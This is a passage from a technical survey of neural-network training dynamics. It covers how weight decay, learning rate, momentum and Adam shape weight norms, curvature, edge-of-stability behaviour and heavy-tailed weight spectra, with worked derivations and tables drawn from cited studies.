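With η = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, weights at their steady size turn by 0.19 degrees per step. The same updates would turn weights with an RMS of 0.02 by about 0.66 degrees per step. Weights that start below their steady size therefore turn faster than the steady rate at first, and weights that start above it turn more slowly.

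The size of the weights depends on the ratio η/λ, while the angle and the time to reach equilibrium depend on the product ηλ. Kosson and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 by changing η and λ while holding their product fixed. The weights grew towards a larger norm in runs with a higher learning rate and less decay, although the predicted angle was the same. In ResNet-50 and a version of GPT-2 with normalised weights, the measured angles converged to the predicted value. Ordinary transformers are not fully scale-invariant, but their angles were often close to the predicted value too.

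With AdamW, the angle the weights turn at each step does not depend on the size of the gradient, so different layers end up turning at similar rates. The angle does depend on it when Adam is combined with a penalty on large weights instead. In a ResNet-18 trained that way, some layers turned about 30 times as fast as others.

Kosson and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a variant of AdamW that holds each weight vector at its starting length and turns it at the predicted rate. The variant reached a loss of 3.18, the same as AdamW, compared with 3.21 for AdamW without weight decay. At least in this model, weight decay helped by changing how fast the weights turned, and their length mattered little.

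### The spectrum keeps its shape

If η/λ affects only the typical size of the weights, changing it should scale all the singular values of a weight matrix by the same factor. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, using Llama-style language models 512 units wide, trained with AdamW and a constant learning rate after a short warmup. Doubling λ shrank the singular values by a factor of about √2 across the spectrum, while raising η and λ together left them almost unchanged. The stable rank should therefore barely respond to either setting, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

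Fan and colleagues then fed random inputs into a small two-layer network and replaced the error signal with random numbers, so there was nothing to learn. After 20,000 steps, the RMS weight had still settled at a value roughly proportional to √(η/λ).

In both the language models and the random-data network, though, the largest singular value grew roughly as the width to the power 0.75, faster than the square-root growth of a matrix with independent entries and a fixed RMS. AdamW can evidently build some structure into the spectrum even from random data. The measurements come from the end of training, after the weights had reached equilibrium, so the results may not hold for the first few thousand steps.

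### Is the alignment momentum or learning?

Ding found that alignment supplies nearly all the growth, and a diagram in the paper labels it "the learning signal". This appears to contradict equilibrium theory, which starts from the fact that gradients are at right angles to scale-invariant weights. Alignment would then be zero.

Momentum resolves much of this, because it tilts the steps outwards even when every gradient is at right angles to the weights. In Heo and colleagues' formula, this outward part adds 2β/(1−β) times the squared step to the squared length of the weights, or 18 times for β = 0.9. Chou derived the same relation, with decay included, for optimisers that normalise their updates. It also holds for Adam if the gradients are independent and v is steady.

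If the gradients were pure noise, alignment's share would therefore be 18/19, or 95%, before decay has any effect, and 47% once decay balances the growth. Ding's measurements run from 93% to 50%. We should expect a large alignment share from Adam with β₁ = 0.9 even if the model learns nothing.

The absolute sizes match too. The last column below comes from the random-walk recurrence with Ding's settings and a starting RMS of 0.02.

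| Step | Alignment divided by squared step (18 for noise) | Measured RMS weight | RMS weight of a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 5,000 | 21 | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| 20,000 | 33 | 0.087 | 0.086 |

Taken at face value, the ratios mean that momentum could account for 84 to 91% of the alignment up to step 10,000 and about half at step 20,000. The rest could come from the learning signal or from Adam's division, which can tilt a step away from perpendicular.

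This doesn't measure the two parts separately, because departures from pure noise can offset each other. In a GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia text, Kosson and colleagues found that the gradients themselves pushed the weights slightly outwards, which adds to alignment, and that each new gradient tended to oppose the accumulated momentum, which reduces alignment. No study yet separates momentum's contribution from that of the learning signal. One way to do so would be to measure how far each new gradient, divided by √v̂, points along the weights before momentum mixes it with older gradients.

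The two theories disagree less than they seem to. Wan et al. and Kosson et al. both note that, with momentum, updates are no longer at right angles to the weights. Kosson et al. handle this by counting each gradient's whole effect at once, as in the derivation of the steady state. The growth that comes from alignment in Ding's budget is then counted as part of the squared step, and the total growth is the same.

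The choice of accounting also affects how to read an experiment by Chou. Chou trained a small vision transformer with a version of AdamW in which the part of each update at right angles to the weights could not change their norm. The norm was almost the same as with ordinary AdamW, and accuracy was 77.15%, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW. Chou concluded that the right-angle geometry matters little. But with a typical β₁ of 0.9, momentum would already have moved about 18/19 of the growth into the part of the update along the weights, so removing the rest would shorten the weights by only about 3%.

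For the published Pythia-70M, however, the random walk predicts weights that are much too large. With that model's learning-rate schedule and the λ of 0.01 that Ding lists for it, a random walk would have reached an RMS of about 0.15 by step 30,000. The fitted scale peaked around then at 0.035, which corresponds to an RMS of about 0.043. Successive gradients may have partly cancelled one another, which would have kept the weights smaller.

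Ding suspects that the training data explains the difference, because Pythia was trained on much more varied text. To test this, Ding continued training Pythia-70M on WikiText-103, and the scale rose from 0.023 to 0.060. But the new run also used a peak learning rate of 0.001 and small batches, and a random walk would have grown by a similar amount under those settings. EleutherAI trained Pythia with batches of about two million tokens, compared with about 12,000 in Ding's runs, so noise could explain the difference just as well as the data could. Ding calls the finding exploratory and leaves a controlled comparison for later.

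### What changes under SGD

Under SGD, unlike Adam, the length of a step follows the size of the gradient, which for scale-invariant weights shrinks as the weights grow. Write G for the average squared gradient norm that the weights would have at length 1. At length ‖W‖ the squared gradient norm is G/‖W‖², so one step of plain SGD changes the squared norm by about

η²G/‖W‖² − 2ηλ‖W‖²

Setting this to zero gives

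‖W‖ = (ηG/(2λ))^(1/4)

Momentum replaces η with the effective learning rate η/(1−β). The appendix to a later version of *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes the balance as a tug-of-war between an outward pull inversely proportional to the cube of the weight norm and an inward pull proportional to the norm.

The fourth root makes SGD's steady norm less sensitive to the settings than AdamW's. Doubling the learning rate lengthens the weights by 19% under SGD and by 41% under AdamW. But SGD's steady norm, unlike AdamW's, also depends on the gradients. If G is 16 times larger in one layer than in another, that layer's weights settle at twice the length, and when gradients shrink during training, the steady norm falls too.

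The angular update does not depend on G, because layers with larger gradients also have longer weights. For SGD with momentum, it is √(2ηλ/(1+β)). With typical settings for image classifiers (η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.9), it is 0.19 degrees, the same as in the AdamW example. The weights approach equilibrium over on the order of (1−β)/(ηλ) steps, or 10,000 here, so weight decay has little effect in the first few hundred steps of SGD, as with AdamW.

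These formulas assume scale invariance. In a layer without it, such as the last layer of ResNet-50, the gradient can have a consistent component along the weights, which acts like slightly more or less weight decay. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, propose a mechanism that does not rely on scale invariance. When a classifier can fit all its training examples, training can lower the usual classification loss further just by enlarging the weights. Weight decay stops that growth, which keeps the loss, and therefore the gradient noise, from shrinking towards zero.

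In one experiment, ResNet-18 was trained on small photographs using SGD, with a large or small learning rate for the first 250 epochs and the same low rate afterwards. With weight decay, the norm of the weights fell quickly and then stayed within a narrow range. Runs with the same weight decay coefficient λ finished with the same norm and the same training loss, but those that started with a large learning rate made fewer errors on new images.

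## What does a larger learning rate do to the path of early training?

Since the weight norms in D'Angelo and colleagues' experiment ended up the same, the large starting learning rate must have changed something the norm does not measure. One possibility is the route the weights take across the loss surface, particularly how steep and sharply curved the loss is along it.

The effect of a larger learning rate η depends on its product with the sharpness S, the steepest curvature of the loss. While ηS is well below 2, the discrete training steps behave like smooth motion on a slightly different loss. Above 2, the weights overshoot further with every step, and this approximation no longer holds.

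### Moderate rates: a slightly different loss

With a tiny learning rate and correspondingly many steps, the weights would trace a smooth curve called gradient flow. A step of ordinary size leaves this curve because its direction is fixed by the gradient at its starting point, while the flow adjusts to the gradient at every point.

Backward error analysis, a method from numerical mathematics, looks for a different loss whose gradient flow passes through the points that the discrete steps reach. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, applied it to gradient descent on the full training set. Write H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L. Over a time η, gradient flow takes the weights from θ to

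θ − η∇L + (η²/2) H∇L + smaller terms

Gradient descent stops at θ − η∇L. To land there, the flow needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L that cancels the last term. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, this is the same as flowing downhill on

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent behaves as if the loss included a penalty on large gradients, and the penalty grows with the learning rate η. The match is approximate, with an error per step proportional to η³, compared with η² for gradient flow on the original loss.

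For example, take one weight w = 1 with the loss ½Sw² and ηS = 0.2. Gradient descent moves it to 0.8, ordinary gradient flow to 0.819 and flow on the changed loss to 0.803. (The penalty exists only in comparison with gradient flow. As *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out, comparing the step with −η∇L would show no difference at all.)

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every minimum of the original loss is still a minimum. What can change is which one the weights reach. Barrett and Dherin show this with a model whose output is the product of two weights, uv, which has to equal a target y. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. A little algebra shows that a discrete step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e is the error uv − y. At a solution, the squared norm of the weights is

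√((u² − v²)² + 4y²)

so reducing the difference between u² and v² shortens the weights. Barrett and Dherin did find that larger learning rates led to solutions with a smaller norm.

One experiment trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, with 50 to 1,600 units per layer and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Higher rates gave smaller gradients when each network reached its best test accuracy. ResNet-18 showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10, and the pattern also appeared when networks were compared after equal numbers of steps or at equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps.

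Mini-batches strengthen the penalty on large gradients. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) averages over the possible orders of the batches in an epoch and finds that SGD penalises the mean squared norm of the mini-batch gradients. Variation between these gradients makes that mean larger than the squared norm of the full gradient, so SGD also favours regions where the mini-batch gradients are similar.

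### Momentum and Adam remember older gradients

Momentum adds another correction, because the velocity contains gradients from points the weights have already left. At the effective learning rate η/(1−β), the weights of k steps ago were at about θ + kη/(1−β)∇L, where the gradient was about ∇L + kη/(1−β)H∇L. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, add up these gradients, each multiplied by βᵏ, and find that the velocity is close to

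(1/(1−β)) ∇( L + ηβ/(2(1−β)²) ‖∇L‖² )

Adding the penalty from the discrete steps brings the coefficient of ‖∇L‖² to η(1+β)/(4(1−β)²). For β = 0.9 this is 47.5η, of which 45η comes from the old gradients. Plain gradient descent at ten times the learning rate, which gives the same effective rate, has a coefficient of 2.5η, so momentum penalises large gradients 19 times as strongly.

However, the formula holds only for a very small learning rate. On a quadratic loss with β = 0.9, the weights overshoot and swing back along any direction whose curvature exceeds about 0.0026/η, which a smooth downhill path would not do.

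Adam uses old gradients in two running averages, which have opposite effects on the step size. When a weight's gradient is shrinking, the older, larger gradients in m̂ lengthen the step, which helps the weights move towards smaller gradients, but their squares in v̂ shorten it. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the shortening is stronger, because the gradients in m̂ are on average 9 steps old and the squared gradients in v̂ are on average 999 steps old. If the gradient has been falling at each step by 0.01% of its present value, Adam's step is about 9% shorter than a sign step. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only 0.1% shorter.

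Cattaneo and colleagues proved that full-batch Adam approximately follows sign descent on the changed loss

L + η (β₁/(1−β₁) − β₂/(1−β₂)) ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The coefficient is −990η for the default settings, −10η for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and zero when the two are equal. A negative coefficient means that Adam favours large gradients. Only when β₁ exceeds β₂, or when the gradients are so small that ε dominates the division, does it penalise them.

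In Cattaneo and Shigida's experiments with full-batch Adam on CIFAR-10, settings with a stronger predicted preference for large gradients gave worse accuracy on new images. This held for ResNets, simple convolutional networks and vision transformers. They found that the corresponding term almost vanishes for Lion, because the sign of an average does not change when the gradients only shrink.

Early in training, the formula is more reliable for the sign of the effect than for its size. The coefficient −990η is too large in magnitude because the formula leaves out factors such as β₂ᵗ, which is still 0.37 after 1,000 steps when β₂ = 0.999. At step 100, the gradients averaged in v̂ are at most 49 steps old on average, which would make the coefficient about −40η. The term also can't be a small correction at the start of training, because 990η‖∇L‖₁ is roughly how much 990 sign steps would lower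 the loss if the gradient stayed the same, and that can exceed the entire loss.

### Batch noise can reverse Adam's preference

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, extended the analysis to noisy gradients. Their theory compares the batch size with the simple noise scale, which is the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared norm of their average. With β₁ fixed at 0.9, the theory predicts that the effect of raising β₂ reverses when the batch size is about twice the noise scale. Raising β₂ strengthens the preference for large gradients in much larger batches and weakens it in much smaller ones.

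This is probably partly because noise makes up most of v̂ when batches are small, so the divisor hardly changes when the average gradient shrinks. Meanwhile, m̂ still includes the older gradients.

One test of the prediction used a Llama-3-style language model with 280 million parameters, trained with AdamW on about 25 billion tokens. Flatness was measured by the largest rise in loss possible when each weight can change by up to the same small amount. Raising β₂ had opposite effects on this measure in the small-batch and large-batch runs, and a small transformer trained on WikiText-2 showed the same reversal. The derivation drops several terms and the measurements come from late in training, so the tests support the predicted direction of the effect more than the exact threshold.

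The noise scale is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio that Kosson and colleagues measured. That ratio was very high at the start of their GPT-2 runs, so their batches were probably well above the threshold at first. If other language models behave similarly, the first steps fall under the large-batch case, in which Adam with β₂ above β₁ favours large gradients.

### Large rates: a catapult with two weights

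The smooth approximation breaks down completely when ηS exceeds 2. On the one-weight loss ½Sw², gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηS at every step. If ηS is 2.5, w goes from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, and it will diverge if the curvature stays fixed.

A network can escape this because its curvature changes as the weights move. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, worked out how, and the smallest version of their model has two weights. The output is f = uv, the target is zero and the loss is f²/2. Let S = u² + v², which is exactly the sharpness wherever the loss is zero and close to it nearby. One step of gradient descent gives

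u′ = u − ηfv,  v′ = v − ηfu

Multiplying the two gives the new output, and adding their squares gives the new S:

f′ = f(1 − ηS + η²f²),  S′ = S + ηf²(ηS − 4)

These formulas are exact. While f is small, the output grows if ηS is above 2. But S falls as long as ηS is below 4, and it falls faster as f grows. Here is a run from u = 2 and v = 0.1 with η = 0.6, where S has to fall below 2/η = 3.33 before training is stable:

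| Step | u | v | Loss | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 4.01 |
| 1 | 1.988 | −0.140 | 0.039 | 3.97 |
| 2 | 1.965 | 0.192 | 0.071 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 1.921 | −0.253 | 0.118 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.848 | 0.307 | 0.161 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 1.743 | −0.322 | 0.157 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 1.635 | 0.265 | 0.094 | 2.74 |
| 8 | 1.542 | 0.075 | 0.007 | 2.38 |
| Limit | 1.536 | 0 | 0 | 2.36 |

The loss rises to eight times its starting value while v jumps back and forth across zero. Meanwhile, the large output shrinks u, and at step 5 the squared norm drops below the limit. The loss then falls to zero. With η = 0.1, the same starting weights would lead to a solution with S = 3.99, so the larger rate makes the squared norm of the final weights about 41% smaller. Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect.

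The cause is the same as in Barrett and Dherin's model. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²f², where η is the learning rate and f is the output. As the output grows, this factor falls further below 1, and a single step removes up to 12% of the difference.

### The catapult in wider networks

The full model of Lewkowycz and colleagues has one hidden layer of n linear units. Its curvature is the sum of all the squared weights divided by n, so lower curvature again means smaller weights. The catapult mainly shrinks the parts of the two layers' weights that do not line up. It takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n, which would be within the first hundred or so for practical networks. The catapult occurs at learning rates between 2/S₀ and 4/S₀, where S₀ is the initial curvature, and training diverges at higher rates.

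Lewkowycz and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in deep non-linear networks trained with SGD on a squared-error loss, without momentum. In a fully connected network on handwritten digits and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the curvature stayed constant early in training when the learning rate was below 2/S₀. At higher rates, the curvature fell below 2/η, and the accompanying rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. Networks with ReLU units could be trained at rates up to about 12/S₀, three times the model's limit, and the researchers suspect that ReLU provides another way to reduce curvature.

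Accuracy after a fixed number of steps was highest for learning rates (η) in the catapult range. When runs were compared at equal values of η times the number of steps, that advantage disappeared for one convolutional network but remained for the Wide ResNet.

### The stability limits of momentum and Adam

Momentum changes the limit. At the boundary between shrinking and growing, the weight flips between +1 and −1 on successive steps. Written with the previous displacement, the momentum update at that point is

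−1 = 1 − ηS + β(1 − (−1))

which gives S = (2 + 2β)/η. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200 without momentum and 380 with β = 0.9. At the same effective learning rate, the comparison is 200 against 3,800, so momentum can train stably where the loss is 19 times as sharp.

Adam's running average multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, which raises the limit to (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η), or 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. This limit applies to the largest curvature after rescaling the loss by Adam's divisors √v̂, not to S itself. A weight with large recent gradients takes shorter steps, so it can tolerate more curvature.

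### Training at the edge of stability

The catapult happens when a network starts out too sharp for its learning rate. Most networks start well below the sharpness limit for their learning rate, and their sharpness then rises towards it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, using full-batch gradient descent on a small network with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

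With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, the limit of 2/η. The weights then began to oscillate along the direction of steepest curvature, and after about 215 steps the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike. Training did not diverge, and the loss rose often over short periods but kept falling over longer ones, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this state the edge of stability. They found it in a range of architectures, and with momentum the sharpness settled at the limit for that method.

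To check that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness, researchers lowered η during training so that the limit rose from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb again and stopped at the new limit. In a VGG network trained with almost infinitely small steps, which effectively removed the limit, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

The researchers did not know why sharpness tends to rise. The two-weight model does not explain the rise, because S only falls in that model. The rise was smaller in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. With the usual classification loss, sharpness dropped at the end of training, when the network's predictions had become confident.

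In 2020, Jastrzębski and colleagues described the moment in SGD training when sharpness first reaches the level where training becomes unstable, and named it the break-even point. With mini-batches, sharpness does not settle at one value. It stays lower when the learning rate is larger or the batches are smaller, perhaps because noise makes training unstable at lower curvature.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) gives a predictive theory of training at the edge of stability. The theory averages out the oscillations to derive a smooth path, which matched the long-term course of real training runs. The calculation is feasible only for small networks and datasets, and it becomes less accurate at very large learning rates.

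### Why Adam can keep moving into sharper regions

In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with full-batch Adam. The rescaled sharpness rose to the predicted limit of 38/η and stayed there, but the ordinary sharpness S kept rising.

At a low learning rate, training went through a repeating cycle. The rescaled sharpness crossed the limit, the weights started to oscillate and the gradients grew. The larger gradients increased v̂, which shortened the steps and brought the rescaled sharpness back below the limit. The oscillation then died down, and S continued to rise. Freezing v̂ mostly stopped S from rising, so the changing divisor is what lets S keep rising under Adam. At a higher learning rate, the instability sometimes ended with the weights moving to a flatter region, much as in a catapult.

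Adam therefore found sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum when both took the same number of steps to reach the solution. When the number of steps differed, either could find the sharper solution, and momentum at a low learning rate found sharper ones than Adam at a high rate. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that Adam may work with so many different settings because its limit is higher and S can keep rising.

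Experiment and theory disagree about how β₂ affects sharpness. In a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that a lower β₂ led to sharper solutions, apparently because v̂ adapted faster. The theory of Cattaneo and colleagues predicts that in full-batch training a higher β₂ should favour large gradients and, by their measure, sharper regions. The conflict could come from the theory's assumption of smooth motion, which oscillations at the edge of stability violate, or from the two groups' different definitions of sharpness.

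### Warmup as a falling limit on curvature

These limits suggest another reason for warmup. The limit on curvature is high at a low learning rate and falls as the rate rises, so a network that starts out too sharp for the peak rate has time to flatten instead of going through a severe catapult.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues trained translation transformers with Adam, raising the learning rate to a peak of 0.001 over a 40,000-step warmup. As the rate rose, the limit on the rescaled sharpness fell from 380,000 at step 4,000 to 38,000 at step 40,000. With batches of 10,240, the rescaled sharpness climbed to the limit and then followed it down. With batches of 1,024, it stayed slightly lower. One of the two architectures became unstable near the end of the warmup, and its rescaled sharpness and loss both spiked.

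Rescaled sharpness also falls when v̂ grows, so a drop doesn't prove that the loss surface became flatter. The evidence for flattening is clearer for SGD with momentum, where earlier work found that warmup reduced the ordinary sharpness of transformers.

A falling limit acts throughout the warmup, whereas Adam's inflated steps occur only at the start. The limit could therefore contribute to the benefit of the very long warmups that Topollai and Choromanska tested, but confirming this would require curvature measurements from those runs. It also doesn't rule out the causes that Kosson and colleagues found, since both would make the earliest steps at a high learning rate harmful.

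### Does lower curvature mean smaller weights?

In the two-weight model and the wide linear network, curvature and weight size are nearly the same thing, so a larger learning rate produces smaller weights. The deep-network experiments by Barrett and Dherin, Lewkowycz and colleagues, and both of Cohen's teams show effects on gradients, curvature and loss, but they do not show that the RMS weight, the kurtosis or the spectrum of the weights changed in the same way.

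Multiplying scale-invariant weights by c divides the curvature by c², so doubling their length cuts the sharpness to a quarter. A plain SGD step lengthens these weights even when it overshoots. If ηS is above 2, they can therefore grow until training becomes stable, whereas in the catapult model the weights have to shrink.

Ding's measurements also conflict with the two-weight model, because a higher peak learning rate made the weights of a small language model larger. However, Ding did not track curvature in those runs, and a random walk would produce similar growth even if the shape of the loss had no effect.

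## Where do heavy tails in the weights come from?

A larger learning rate can change the spectrum of a weight matrix as well as the size of its weights. In large trained networks, the biggest eigenvalues often follow a power law instead of stopping at the Marchenko-Pastur edge, with the density of eigenvalues at size x proportional to x^(−α). A lower exponent α means a heavier tail. For example, the number of eigenvalues above 2x is a quarter of the number above x when α is 3, and half when α is 2.

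Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney drew attention to this pattern in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*. They fitted power laws to 24 layers from image classifiers and 82 from language models of the time, and more than 80% of the exponents fell between 2 and 4. They called it heavy-tailed self-regularisation because training seemed to restrict the weights much as a penalty in the loss would, even though the loss had none.

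### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney sorted spectra into five main phases and one extreme case:

| Phase | What the spectrum looks like |
|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur range fits it |
| Bleeding-out | Some eigenvalues lie just beyond the edge |
| Bulk+spikes | One or more eigenvalues stand well clear of the edge |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs into a tail, with some spikes |
| Heavy-tailed | There is no clear edge, and a power law fits better |
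| Rank-collapse (the "+1") | Many eigenvalues are zero |

The phases can describe finished networks or stages of a single training run. In a small version of the image classifier AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16, one layer went from random-like to bulk+spikes within a few epochs. After that its spectrum changed little, except that the largest eigenvalue grew somewhat.

Martin and Mahoney then changed only the batch size. With batches of 250 or more, the same layer's eigenvalue spectrum still looked random-like at the end of training. With batches of 100, some eigenvalues spread beyond the range expected of a random matrix. Clear spikes appeared at 32, and the spectrum became heavy-tailed at 2. Accuracy on new images rose as the batches shrank. Martin and Mahoney suggested that small batches let training pick up finer correlations in the data.

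Smaller batches make the gradients noisier, but they also increase the number of steps, and one pass through the data takes 250 times as many steps with batches of 2 as with batches of 500. Networks trained with batches larger than about 100 also fitted their training data less well, so they may have been less far along in training. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tails came from noise or from the weights moving further in total.

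### How noise can produce extreme weights

Mini-batch noise can create a heavy tail even when nothing in the data has one. Take a model with one weight w, which predicts y from an input a with the loss ½(aw − y)². The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the labels are aw* plus some random noise, so w* is the best weight. Write e for the error w − w*. One SGD step with b examples gives

new e = (1 − ηh)e + ηr

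Here h is the average of the squares of the b inputs, and r is the average of each input times its label noise. The first term multiplies the error by a random factor, which produces the heavy tail. The second adds noise to the error, as in a random walk.

For example, with η = 0.5 and b = 1, an input of 3 gives h = 9 and multiplies the error by −3.5. About 95% of inputs fall between −2 and 2, and these shrink the error. But when several large inputs arrive close together, their factors multiply and move the weight far from w*.

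The variance of the weight stays finite only if the mean squared factor is below 1. The average of h is 1 and the average of h² is 1 + 2/b, so the mean squared factor is

1 − 2η + η²(1 + 2/b)

This reaches 1 when

η = 2b/(b + 2)

| Batch size | Learning rate at which the variance becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 2 |

The last row is the ordinary stability limit, 2/S, for a loss with sharpness 1.

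Training need not diverge above the threshold, because it converges as long as the average logarithm of the factor's size is negative. For b = 1, this holds until η reaches about 2.4. Between 0.67 and 2.4, the weight therefore settles into a stable distribution with infinite variance. The weight is usually near w* but occasionally very far from it.

The chance that the error exceeds some large value t falls as t^(−k), where k is the power at which the average of |1 − ηh|ᵏ equals 1. As the learning rate η rises, k falls. For b = 1, it reaches 4 at η = 0.38, where the kurtosis becomes infinite. The variance becomes infinite at a higher learning rate, the variance threshold, where k is 2.

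*The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) proved the general version for linear regression with d weights, batch size b and Gaussian inputs of variance σ². The threshold is 2b/(σ²(d + b + 1)). With unit variance and batches of 8, it falls from 1.6 for one weight to 0.15 for 100 weights. The paper also showed that tails get heavier with a larger learning rate, more weights or higher curvature, and lighter with larger batches. The weights approach their final distribution exponentially fast, so a heavy tail can appear early in this model.

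Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2020), in *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, extended the argument to other losses and optimisers. They proved that the settled distribution is heavy-tailed if, at any distance from the optimum, the next step has at least some fixed chance of increasing that distance by a fixed percentage. More varied data and, perhaps surprisingly, a stronger penalty on large weights also tend to make the tail heavier.

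Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues suspected that their infinite-variance range corresponds to the catapult range of Lewkowycz and colleagues, since both lie between ordinary convergence and divergence. But the mechanisms differ. The catapult can happen without noise and ends when the curvature falls, whereas in linear regression the average curvature is fixed and the large excursions recur.

### Heavy-tailed weights are not a heavy-tailed spectrum

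Both sets of theorems describe the distribution of final weights across many repeated training runs, not the singular values of one trained matrix. Hodgkinson and Mahoney acknowledged this and left the proof for spectra as an open problem.

If a matrix had independent entries with heavy enough tails, its spectrum would be heavy-tailed too. But according to *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), trained matrices typically have heavy-tailed spectra without heavy-tailed entries, and the multiplicative-noise effect seems to occur mainly when training is chaotic. The shuffled VGG16 layer in *SETOL* also suggests that heavy-tailed spectra don't depend on heavy-tailed entries.

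Language models complicate this, because the isolated, very large weights that Ding found in them can create spikes. But *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (Liu, 2026) compared the spectra of weight matrices from Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B with those of shuffled copies and found structure in the upper tail that the shuffled copies lacked, so at least part of the tails must come from how the weights are arranged.

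The noise theory also seems to be wrong about which optimiser produces heavier tails. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues ran linear regression with 100 weights, using learning rates η from 0.02 to 0.2 and batch sizes b from 1 to 20. Under SGD, the tails at large η/b became so heavy that even the mean was undefined. With RMSProp, which divides each gradient by a running RMS much as Adam does, the weights stayed close to Gaussian in most runs. Hodgkinson and Mahoney also expected momentum and Adam to damp extreme fluctuations. But in the small networks where researchers have compared spectra directly, Adam produces heavier tails than SGD.

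Another possibility is that the gradient noise is itself heavy-tailed and passes its tail directly to the weights. Measurements conflict on whether the noise is heavy-tailed. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) found noise with lighter tails than any power law in its tests. This is consistent with the theorems, because multiplicative noise can produce heavy-tailed weights from light-tailed gradients. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found heavy-tailed noise when training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text. The typical size of that noise also grew in proportion to the gradient. The results may differ because the papers used different models and data. Neither paper traces how the noise affects the spectrum of the weights.

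### A spike from one large step

Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, produced heavy-tailed spectra without gradient noise. They used a network with 1,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,500 units, and calculated every gradient from all 2,000 training examples. The labels came from a "teacher" function that depends on the input along only one direction, plus a little label noise. They trained the first layer with gradient descent or Adam and kept the output weights fixed.

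At the start of training, the gradient is close to a rank-one matrix: its rows are nearly multiples of one another. This is because each hidden unit receives much the same signal about which input direction matters, multiplied by that unit's own output weight. A rank-one matrix has only one non-zero singular value, so adding a large enough one to a random matrix creates a spike in the singular values of the sum.

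Adam's sign-like first step makes this spike especially large for the distance each weight moves. The signs of a rank-one matrix also form a rank-one matrix, and every entry has the same magnitude. If the step moves each weight by s, the singular value it adds is

s√(1,500 × 1,000) = 1,225s

The starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, so their largest singular value is about √1,500 + √1,000, or 70. Moving every weight by 0.1 adds a singular value of 122. According to random-matrix theory, a spike begins to separate from the other singular values once the added singular value exceeds (1,500 × 1,000)^(1/4), or about 35. Moving each weight by only 3% of a standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold, and such a small change would hardly show in a histogram.

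Kothapalli and colleagues saw a spike after one Adam step with a learning rate of 0.1, whereas gradient descent needed a learning rate of 2,000 because the gradients were tiny. They also proved that a learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden units is enough for Adam's first update to match the largest singular value of the starting matrix.

These learning rates are not directly comparable with those used for language models. The starting weights are about 50 times larger than a typical 0.02, and this version of Adam has no bias correction. With the usual β values, the first step is 3.16η, so η = 0.1 moves each weight by 0.32 standard deviations. In a language model with η = 0.001 and no warmup, the first step would move each weight by 0.05 standard deviations.

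That is still more than the 3% needed for a spike in a matrix of this size. With a linear warmup over 1,000 steps, the total movement would reach 3% after about 35 steps if every update followed the same rank-one pattern. Real language-model gradients are less uniform, so this is only a rough estimate of how early a spike could appear.

### From spike to tail

Further large steps turned the spike into a tail. With η = 0.2, Kothapalli and colleagues saw a clear spike after step 1. By step 5 the edge of the bulk had begun to blur, and around step 50 a heavy tail appeared. The learning rate greatly affected how long this took:

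| Adam's learning rate | Steps after which they found a heavy tail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 (none at 10,000) |

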